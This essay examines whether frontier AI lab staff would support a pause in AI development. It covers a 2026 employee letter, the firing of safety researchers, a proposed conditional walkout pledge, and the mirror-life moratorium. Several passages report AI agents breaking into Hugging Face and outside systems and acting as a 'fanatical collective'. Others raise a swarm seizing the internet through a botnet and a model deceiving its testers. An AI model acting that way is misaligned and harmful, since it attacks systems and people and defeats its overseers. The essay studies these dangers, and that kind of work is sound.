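A company that chose to pause would differ from OpenAI in other ways. Its chief executive would probably support the decision, so a revolt would have no obvious leader. In 2023 Altman and Brockman led the opposition, and their supporters could follow them to Microsoft. A company that paused could also show its staff the evidence of danger. OpenAI's directors explained so little that, by Hagey's account, they persuaded neither the executives nor the employees. Staff who learned that a model had broken into outside systems might still oppose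 a pause, but they would know the reason for it.

Microsoft's offer was unusual too. Its partnership with OpenAI already gave it broad access to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to commercialise it, so the staff could have moved there and continued much the same work. Nadella also had a $13 billion investment to protect, and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. An ordinary rival would have no such reason to hire 770 people at once, and would probably make offers only to the best few dozen. A pause by one company therefore seems more likely to cause a steady loss of senior researchers than a mass walkout.

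The directors' reason for giving way applies more directly to a pause. Toner said that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue OpenAI's mission. If the staff had resumed their work at Microsoft, the directors would have kept control of an almost empty company. A board that pauses on safety grounds likewise gains little if its researchers carry on elsewhere, even if its directors don't care about profit or their own positions.

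The revolt may also have made a later pause at OpenAI less likely. It removed directors with expertise in AI safety and governance. Nadella vetoed some proposed replacements and approved others, and his own suggestions were mostly general business leaders. He testified, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI did stop some training in August 2026, but only for two weeks.

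### Preparing staff for a pause

The post proposes several ways to make a pause easier for staff to accept, starting with early notice. A company could run an internal prediction market, where employees bet on whether a pause will begin by a certain date, with prices giving a rough probability. If a pause seemed likely to begin within a year, the company would tell everyone. This would avoid a shock like that of 17 November, but it would also give opponents a year to organise or find other jobs. Anthropic's stock-market listing adds a complication, because an employee of a listed company who knew that a pause was likely would probably have inside information, and might not be allowed to sell shares until the public knew.

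The second measure is for the company to keep an up-to-date reorganisation plan, so that fewer people are left without work. A commenter suggests also giving every employee a "pause role", a research project or team to join if a pause began. This is difficult because the work needed depends on the reason for the pause. If a model were stolen, the company would need security engineers, but if a model deceived its testers, it would need people who can study the model's internal workings.

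One commenter thinks the post exaggerates the difficulty, because software companies often move people between very different teams and sometimes reorganise a large part of the company at once. The commenter argues that most support work would barely change in a pause, since the people who run the servers and those who collect and clean data mostly don't care much what the servers or data are used for. Only the researchers would need new projects, and good researchers probably have ideas for safety work that they haven't had time to pursue.

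Another comment counters that large companies have rarely moved much of their staff to different work within days or weeks. Many companies did so at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they would have lost much of their profit otherwise. A company deciding whether to pause would face no such pressure, and might struggle to persuade its staff that the change was necessary.

The commenter who defends reorganisation is probably right about engineers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work in 2026. But those engineers were a small part of its workforce, and the post is mainly about capabilities researchers. Staff who are willing to change projects may also still resent the fall in the value of their shares, which a reorganisation would not prevent.

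The post suggests offering paid time off, possibly for several years, to employees who remain unhappy. This would suit someone who wants a rest or has a young family, but a researcher who wants to keep working on the most capable models would still prefer a rival's offer. One sceptical commenter adds that a company would be spending its savings on idle researchers while it lost its lead, and that newcomers would eventually learn to do the same work.

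Anthropic had already committed, in the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to managing its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". A commenter who appears to work at Anthropic cited this commitment and agreed that a pause would be stressful, but expected the stress to come from whatever had made the pause necessary.

The post also recommends a culture in which people admire colleagues who make small personal sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's recruiters reportedly already look for such people, but for many of its staff the sacrifice would now be millions of dollars.

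Two commenters therefore focus on how companies pay their staff. One wants companies to pay mainly in money that would keep its value if capabilities work stopped, rather than in claims on future profits. This would reduce the conflict of interest but be very expensive. Paying OpenAI's 2025 stock awards in cash would have used nearly half of the company's revenue.

The other commenter suggests that companies buy back shares they have already given to staff. Buying all of them is no longer feasible at Anthropic, whose employees' equity was worth about 33 times what OpenAI spent on its August 2026 buyback. A limited buyback looks more practical. Buying $1 million of shares from each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would cost about $5.3 billion and let most of them live through a long pause without hardship. Recent recruits might not have that much vested stock, so the company would have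 to let some of their shares vest early.

A buyback would give staff the full benefit only if it came before investors expected a pause, because that expectation would make the shares worth less. But if the company bought at the old price while secretly planning a pause, it would favour employees over its other shareholders, who might sue. Regular buybacks, begun years before any pause, would avoid both problems, but employees who had sold their shares would still have less reason to stay.

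The post's last proposal, an agreement between companies to pause together, is the only one that would remove a rival's job offer. The agreement would have to include any large technology firm with enough chips to take over the work, as Microsoft could have done in 2023. One commenter expects governments to step in first by nationalising the companies and forbidding researchers to work for anyone else. That would also end the bidding for staff, but the commenter suspects that a government in control of the technology would refuse to pause because of its military value.

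## AI employees who asked for a slowdown in 2026

In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling for the return of Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had dismissed. In July 2026 more than a thousand people at OpenAI and its rivals signed a letter about slowing AI development. The 2026 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned on the day of Altman's dismissal and had since become OpenAI's chief scientist. Their signatures suggest that AI workers don't simply oppose anything that threatens their work. But the signatories did not offer to stop working, and they did not ask anyone else to stop yet.

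### The letter of 28 July

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Mowshowitz gives the employees' full reasoning in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, AI systems might improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them, so society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and nobody yet has the tools to slow all of them together.

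The signatories wanted a way to slow down later. Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that their request "is not a call to stop". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories. "They don't want a pause", he said in an interview with Nolan (2026) for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. He said they were worried about how the technology was advancing and wanted to be able to slow down at some point with a third party's support.

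Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, thinks its careful wording won it many signatures. People could sign if they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but doubted that one was needed yet, and the word "pace" put off fewer of them than "pause" would have. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress but thought it understated the danger. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but expected the word "stop" to lose a lot of signatories. If he is right, many people who signed would not have asked for even the option to stop.

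### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from that day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total reached 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 at the start of August.

Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

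| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough estimates. LinkedIn lists far more people at OpenAI than the 8,000 the company planned to employ by the end of the year, so OpenAI's true share was probably higher, at 4.4% or more. Google's may be too high, because the headcount appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while some signatories worked elsewhere in Google.

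The shares of AI companies' staff who signed in 2026 are far below the 97% of OpenAI's staff who signed a letter in 2023. That letter concerned their own company and a share sale due within weeks, so they had strong reasons to sign quickly. Those who didn't sign in 2026 may have disagreed with the request, missed the letter, or preferred to keep out of public debates.

Support was much stronger among the senior leaders who would have to order a pause or carry one out. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

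Some signatories also did the work that a pause would halt first. Those from OpenAI included the lead for the systems used in pretraining (the first stage of training) and several people in reinforcement learning. Others were safety researchers, recruiters and salespeople. Many entries give no job title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", so the list cannot show what proportion of capabilities researchers signed.

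OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that supplied most of the names, both endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign it without defying their employer. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared consequences at work, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention.

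The signatories' published comments vary widely. Vie McCoy of OpenAI was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought that having no plan for one was negligent. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, had once wished big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they were harder.

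None of these four offered to stop alone. Their colleague Leo Gao wrote that nobody was willing to, and that everyone therefore had to slow down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closer to proposing voluntary action. In a comment quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), he wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

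### Three statements in September

In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki went further than the letter. He believed that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In the passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies shared a safety standard.

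He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he thought broader measures were necessary too, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. This is weaker than a conditional pause, because he named no danger sign that would require the company to stop. One reason he gave to continue was that companies might need much smarter models quickly to defend against other AI systems, although he warned against letting that become "an excuse for recklessness", as Willison (2026) records.

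OpenAI was not slowing down much at the time. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. On the day of the essay, it reported that experiments per researcher had peaked in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI halted some training for two weeks that month, so its researchers evidently still had plenty of work despite the halt.

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many of OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed no one else would act responsibly and so they had to reach superintelligence first.

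Coxon was optimistic about an agreement among American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway", a reason close to the excuse Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade and that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

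Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they saw much the same danger. Coxon's resignation is better evidence than any signature that someone would stop alone, because he gave up a job at a company that was about to list its shares, and would normally have lost any shares that had not vested. But he was one of more than a thousand signatories, and any who resigned more quietly would not have made the news.

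Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

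He had thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
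3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its promises, but their presence would not slow its research. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that some forms of the second step would need government support because they were legally difficult. (Within a week, chatbot subscribers had brought an antitrust suit over the leaders' support for a slowdown.)

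Altman and Elon Musk both agreed with the essay, but President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had also opposed one on the day Coxon resigned, saying "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause". The companies' leaders could therefore ask for a binding slowdown with little risk that the government would soon impose one.

### Whether the calls serve the companies

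Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf argues that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any that got in its way. Karpf also writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public"; Anthropic listed its shares two months later.

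Karpf objects to embedded evaluators because of their career incentives. They would sit beside Anthropic's staff, have the same skills and study the same models. Karpf argues that if they earned a fifth as much as the staff, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, while equal pay would come from funders with a large stake in the company. Banks also have supervisors in their offices, but only because governments require it.

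EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) sets out what the leading companies might gain from a slowdown:

- It could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence.
- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese rivals.
- The companies could turn from research to profits.
- They would have a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving.

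The last of these was unconvincing even at the time. In the ten days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The first three are more plausible. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was developing safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

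Amodei noted in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit itself). He did not deny that his plan would protect the company's position, and wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. Both a cynical executive and a sincere one who feared losing ground to rivals would want that.

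Coxon gives the best reply to the charge that the fears were marketing. He wrote that they were "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people expressed them more strongly in private than in the press. He may still have owned Anthropic shares, but he accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise their price. His account is evidence that the people he worked with were sincere, but it doesn't rebut Karpf's view that sincere people can still put their company first.

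The commercial explanation also fits the executives better than their staff. A pause by every company would cost the hypothetical 27-year-old engineer about ten times as much as a pause by their employer alone, because the engineer could then join a rival. An employee who cared only about money would therefore much prefer their employer to pause alone. The signatories asked for the tools to slow every company, although they risked little by asking because no such slowdown was in prospect.

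### The October dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had signed the July letter. The company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied the allegation against them in an open letter on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

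Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

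Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. OpenAI did not dismiss them for wanting a slowdown, and a month earlier its own chief scientist had publicly hoped for one. The case is therefore weak evidence about the risks of calling for a pause. It is stronger evidence about the risks of working with outsiders on safety, since people whose jobs included that work lost their jobs in a dispute over how they had done it.

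The dismissals may matter more for their effect on colleagues than for the three jobs lost. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). If they are right, the first step of Amodei's plan, which OpenAI had also accepted, will be harder to carry out, because evaluators inside a company learn much less if its staff are unsure what they may tell them.

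### Support for a shared slowdown and willingness to stop alone

Signing the July letter suggests that an employee might some day prefer a slowdown by all AI companies to a continued race. It is not evidence of whether they would prefer their own company slowing down alone to a continued race. Many signatories probably rank a shared slowdown first, a continued race second and slowing alone last. Someone with that ranking can sincerely ask for a binding slowdown while helping to train a more capable model.

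Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing while the others slow down. In that case, every company would be tempted to cheat on an agreement, so it would need enforcement. But if companies would rather slow down whenever the others do, they mainly need proof that the others have slowed. The signatures are not enough to tell which description is right.

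Employees might refuse to stop alone because they think it would achieve nothing, since a less careful company would take the lead, or because they do not want to lose their pay and their work. An agreement that bound every company would remove the first reason but strengthen the second.

Researchers could use an anonymous survey to find out whether competition or money is the main obstacle to staff supporting a pause. They would ask randomly chosen groups of staff whether they would support a one-year halt to capabilities research, varying whether only their employer stopped or every company did, and whether their pay and the value of their shares were protected. The main obstacle would be competition if support rose sharply when every company stopped, or money if it rose sharply when pay and shares were protected. The survey would have to include people who had not signed the letter, since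 those who chose to sign may differ from other staff.

Answering a survey also takes little commitment, so it would help to know what people do. Researchers could follow the careers of the 867 people who signed under their own names, and compare them with colleagues who had similar jobs and joined at about the same time. This would show whether signatories were more likely to leave capabilities research, and whether those who left joined another frontier company. If employees could pledge to walk out on condition that a certain number of others did too, the number each person chose would show how much company they wanted before acting.

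The halts of summer 2026 offer the most direct test of whether signing the letter predicts how a researcher would behave in a longer halt. OpenAI and Anthropic know how many of the affected researchers asked to change teams, complained or resigned while training was stopped, and which of them had publicly signed the letter. If signatories accepted the halts more readily than their colleagues did, that would be some evidence that it does.

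## A proposed walkout pledge and the halt to mirror-life research

A conditional pledge might suit a researcher who wants a shared slowdown but won't stop alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post published on LessWrong in May 2026, proposes one in which each signer would stop capabilities research for K months if at least N employees at every frontier AI company also signed. The author took the idea partly from biologists who gave up trying to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things, though those biologists had far less to lose than AI researchers do.

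### How the pledge would work

The author leaves N and K open and would start by surveying people at the frontier companies, asking whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what prevents them. AI safety organisations could learn from even a discouraging result which obstacles to work on.

If enough people found some version of the pledge acceptable, organisers would build a secure website to collect signatures. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names confidential. The public would see only a tally for each company, under a label such as "Org. A". Signers could watch the tallies to see whether a walkout was getting close and plan accordingly. Once every tally reached N, the organisers would publish the names and the signers would stop capabilities research for at least K months.

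Researchers could spend that time on holiday, sabbatical or unpaid leave, or walk out against company policy. They could also keep coming to the office but refuse to do anything except safety research. The author hopes this would give safety research time to advance and show governments how worried the researchers are.

The provisional list has seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Suppose that N is 100 and K is 3, and that the tallies are as follows (**all the figures are invented**):

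| Company | Signers | Signatures still needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 240 | 0 |
| B | 190 | 0 |
| C | 160 | 0 |
| D | 130 | 0 |
| E | 115 | 0 |
| F | 105 | 0 |
| G | 60 | 40 |

Suppose a thousand people have signed the pledge, but company G is 40 signatures short. Nobody stops work, and another 500 signatures at company A would not change that, because the walkout starts only when every company has enough signatures.

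Under this rule, signers know that people at every rival will stop too. One commenter estimated that the companies they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need people from xAI to join. But the rule also makes a walkout unlikely. If each company had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven did. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise this to 33%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because people might be more willing to sign as tallies rose at other companies.

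The same N is also much harder to reach at a small company. By Scher and colleagues' count, 100 people would be 9% of the contributors Google named for Gemini 1.5 but half of those DeepSeek named for its V3 model. A fixed percentage of each company's researchers would be fairer, but the organisers would need to know how many researchers each company has. Support would probably be uneven too, since even the July 2026 letter, which required no sacrifice, had far more signatories at Anthropic than at Meta.

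The author argues that the tallies would be stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, because signers would be promising to make a sacrifice. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely signers think a walkout is. Someone who is sure that xAI's staff will never reach N can sign without expecting to lose any pay. The author would also let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, so some might sign early and withdraw when the last company was nearly at N. Organisers could discourage this by letting only people who had changed jobs withdraw once every company was within ten signatures of N.

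If few people signed, the author would cite this as evidence that governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself. Opponents of regulation could use the same result to argue that the people closest to the technology are not very worried. The survey would help settle which interpretation is right by recording why people refused.

### What signers would risk

A leak before the walkout could reveal signers' names to their employers before the others had joined them. The organisers would need to check where each person worked without alerting the company, and the author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The survey would also probably need approval from a research ethics board, so the organisers would have to find a university or similar partner.

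Signers would not have to resign, but a company could dismiss them for walking out. They might also damage their careers and reputations, and some don't have enough savings to go without pay. For the hypothetical 27-year-old engineer, three months without salary or vesting would cost $337,500. If dismissed, the engineer would also lose the unvested part of a $4 million grant. OpenAI's staff took a much smaller risk when they threatened to leave in 2023, because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs.

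Foreign researchers who joined the walkout could lose their right to stay in the United States. An H-1B visa lets a skilled foreign worker work for a sponsoring American employer, and holders who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. If a company dismissed such a researcher at the start of a three-month walkout, the 60 days would run out before the walkout ended. Other AI companies might well be the employers most eager to sponsor the researcher, but taking a capabilities job at one would break the pledge.

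Many people could be in this position. The author cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some of them will have become citizens or permanent residents. A fund that replaced lost salaries would not solve the visa problem, so the organisers would need to find employers willing to sponsor dismissed signers for work other than capabilities research.

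Staff at the Chinese companies may face even greater risks. The author expects closer government scrutiny and says this kind of collective action has fewer precedents in China, so the consequences could go beyond losing a job. Because every company must reach N, these employees could end up deciding whether anyone walks out.

Other researchers may not want to sign the pledge even if signing is safe. An essay by Daniel Eth discusses why people who fear extinction from AI don't quit their jobs. Some think their own work isn't dangerous, and others think the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks, so better protection for signers would not change their minds.

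### The scientists who gave up mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might not be able to stop a mirror bacterium. Nobody has created mirror life, but scientists might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026).

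In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes (2026) in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation then awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of the scientists who shared the money. The project included an assessment of the risks, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*.

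No immunologist had attended the 2019 meeting. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to study the danger around then, and in February 2022 he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find a mistake in the argument, but none could. In late 2023 and early 2024, a larger group that included Adamala tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Glass became worried in early 2024, when Relman and a colleague visited him to go through the arguments.

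On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* called for a halt to mirror-life research, supported by a 299-page technical report. They included Glass, Adamala and other former leaders of the effort to create mirror life. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence of their safety. UNESCO later recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. By July 2026 no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror microbe, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

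The scientists gave up little money. The two grants together were worth less than three times OpenAI's average stock award per employee in 2025. Several laboratories had shared the grants and had presumably spent much of the money by 2024. However, the scientists gave up a project that fascinated them. Adamala told Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, "if we could make a mirror cell, then we could make anything".

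The biologists Adamala and Glass also had plenty of other work. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they explain that they had spent much of their careers on synthetic cells made from ordinary molecules, research they could continue. Laboratories could also keep making small mirror molecules for drugs, because chemists can produce many of them without mirror cells.

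Adamala's career has flourished since. In July 2026 her team announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that feeds, grows and divides. She has helped to found a non-profit to develop it, and her colleague Drew Endy expects the organisation to spend hundreds of millions of dollars over the next decade (Zimmer and Hernandez, 2026). The halt required her to drop one project, but she kept her laboratory and her reputation and could still work in most of her field.

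The closest counterpart to an AI capabilities researcher is Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China. Zhu has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Adamala and others would stop research at that point because they think getting from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu disagrees, arguing that mirror ribosomes could make useful medicines and that a large gap separates them from mirror life. He may well be right about the medicines, but he is also one of the leading critics of a stricter halt that would end his main work.

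Other scientists doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Zadeh that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural organisms and struggle to find food. Esvelt, however, told Ornes that nobody had seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. This disagreement has not yet seriously tested whether researchers will keep to the halt, because mirror life is so far off that no laboratory is close to profiting from it.

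Unlike signatories to the proposed pledge, Adamala and Glass did not need to wait for a set number of colleagues to join them, because very few laboratories wanted to make mirror life and stopping early gave no strong rival an immediate advantage. They changed their minds after a long joint attempt to prove the warnings wrong. Frontier AI companies could similarly let capabilities researchers from several companies examine the evidence of danger together. These researchers would be less likely to agree, because many of them expect great benefits from the work and hold shares whose value depends on it.

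Public funders and publishers can also help enforce a halt in biology. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told Zadeh that they are "the real levers of scientific careers". AI companies pay for their own research and keep much of it secret, so a refusal by public funders or journals to fund or publish their work would hardly affect them. Investors and chip suppliers have more influence, but they make money when AI companies grow.

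### The Asilomar conference

Biologists had already observed a moratorium on certain experiments of their own from 1974 to 1976, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (2012). Recombinant DNA techniques let them move genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss rules for the work, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules in June 1976.

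The scientists disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, objected to delaying research over "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that participants at the meeting did not start setting guidelines until lawyers raised the issue of liability.

Asilomar is a better model for a temporary pause than the halt to mirror-life research, because researchers could expect to resume their experiments under new rules. The AI pledge has an end date but no safety standard for companies to meet before work resumes. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes an alternative in which researchers agree to halt a category of work until they are confident it is safe. This would suit people who fear a particular danger, but people without savings would find it harder to accept because they wouldn't know how long they would go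 without pay.

A later NIH ban on experiments with microbes that could cause pandemics shows that a formal halt can also be hard to verify. The NIH lifted the ban in 2017 after three years. Lentzos told Zadeh that many results appeared as soon as it ended, which suggested that work had continued during the ban. Researchers at AI companies could likewise sign the pledge and quietly keep helping their colleagues.

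### Whether worried researchers should leave

People who worry about AI disagree about whether a researcher should quit without waiting for others, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, or stay, as Evan Hubinger did.

Supporters of leaving argue that resignations deprive AI companies of labour and legitimacy. A company with fewer researchers will probably make slower progress until it replaces them. Its work also looks more acceptable while people who understand the dangers are willing to do it. The pledge's author suspects that the public underestimates the risks because the researchers who know most about them keep working. A researcher who resigns and explains why can correct that impression, as Coxon tried to do.

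Supporters of staying reply that only worried people will leave and the rest will carry on working. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them very worried, and 50 of those resign. The company loses 5% of its researchers, but only until it fills the vacancies. If the newcomers are not worried, the share of worried researchers falls from 10% to 5% and stays there. The resignations would then have delayed the company briefly and removed half the people most likely to report a danger or argue for a pause.

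How much this matters depends on what those people would have done if they had stayed. A safety researcher whose methods go into the company's products may do a great deal to reduce the danger, but a capabilities researcher who has private doubts and still makes each model more powerful does little. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for capabilities researchers, especially if they are hard to replace. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October somewhat weakens the case for staying, because it may have made their colleagues more reluctant to raise concerns.

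Public attention is another reason to leave, at least for the first few people who do. Coxon's posts drew a very large audience, but the tenth similar resignation would probably attract much less interest. Someone who leaves quietly would have little effect on public opinion.

The pledge is partly a compromise between leaving and staying, because signers would stop together for a limited time and then go back to their jobs. But most signers would be people who worry about AI, so if the companies dismissed them all, each company would lose many of its most cautious capabilities researchers at once, which supporters of staying want to avoid. Signers who came to work but did only safety research might be less likely to lose their jobs, because they would still be useful to the company.

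### How much leverage researchers still have

A walkout is a weaker threat if AI can do the signers' work. One commenter on the pledge suggested that progress might depend mainly on chips and data, and much less on researchers. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the researchers might be losing their chance to have a major impact.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed without human help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

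This does not mean that agents could do 46% of OpenAI's research, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and probably keep many that they expect agents to fail. Agents also failed at more than half of the tasks of this length, so people had to spot the failures and deal with them. Some of the most valuable research decisions, such as which training method to spend months on, don't fit into a task of a few hours.

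The amount of work agents do has still grown quickly. Median use of agents in OpenAI's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August.

The effect of a walkout depends heavily on how much supervision those agents need. Suppose 100 researchers each run agents at that rate, which gives 410 workdays of human and agent work per day, and 30 of them walk out. If the other 70 can supervise only their own agents, the total falls by 30%, to 287. If they can take over their absent colleagues' agents as well, it falls by only 7%, to 380. (This counts an agent-workday as equal to a human one, which probably overstates what the agents contribute.)

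Automation may increase the leverage of a few people even as it reduces everyone else's. A senior researcher who chooses experiments for a large team of AI agents directs more work than before, so their absence could cause a longer delay, while an engineer who mostly writes routine code is becoming easier to do without. The pledge counts their signatures equally. Organisers who wanted to slow research would do better to set a separate threshold for the people who lead training runs and choose experiments, although an employer could more easily identify the members of such a small group.

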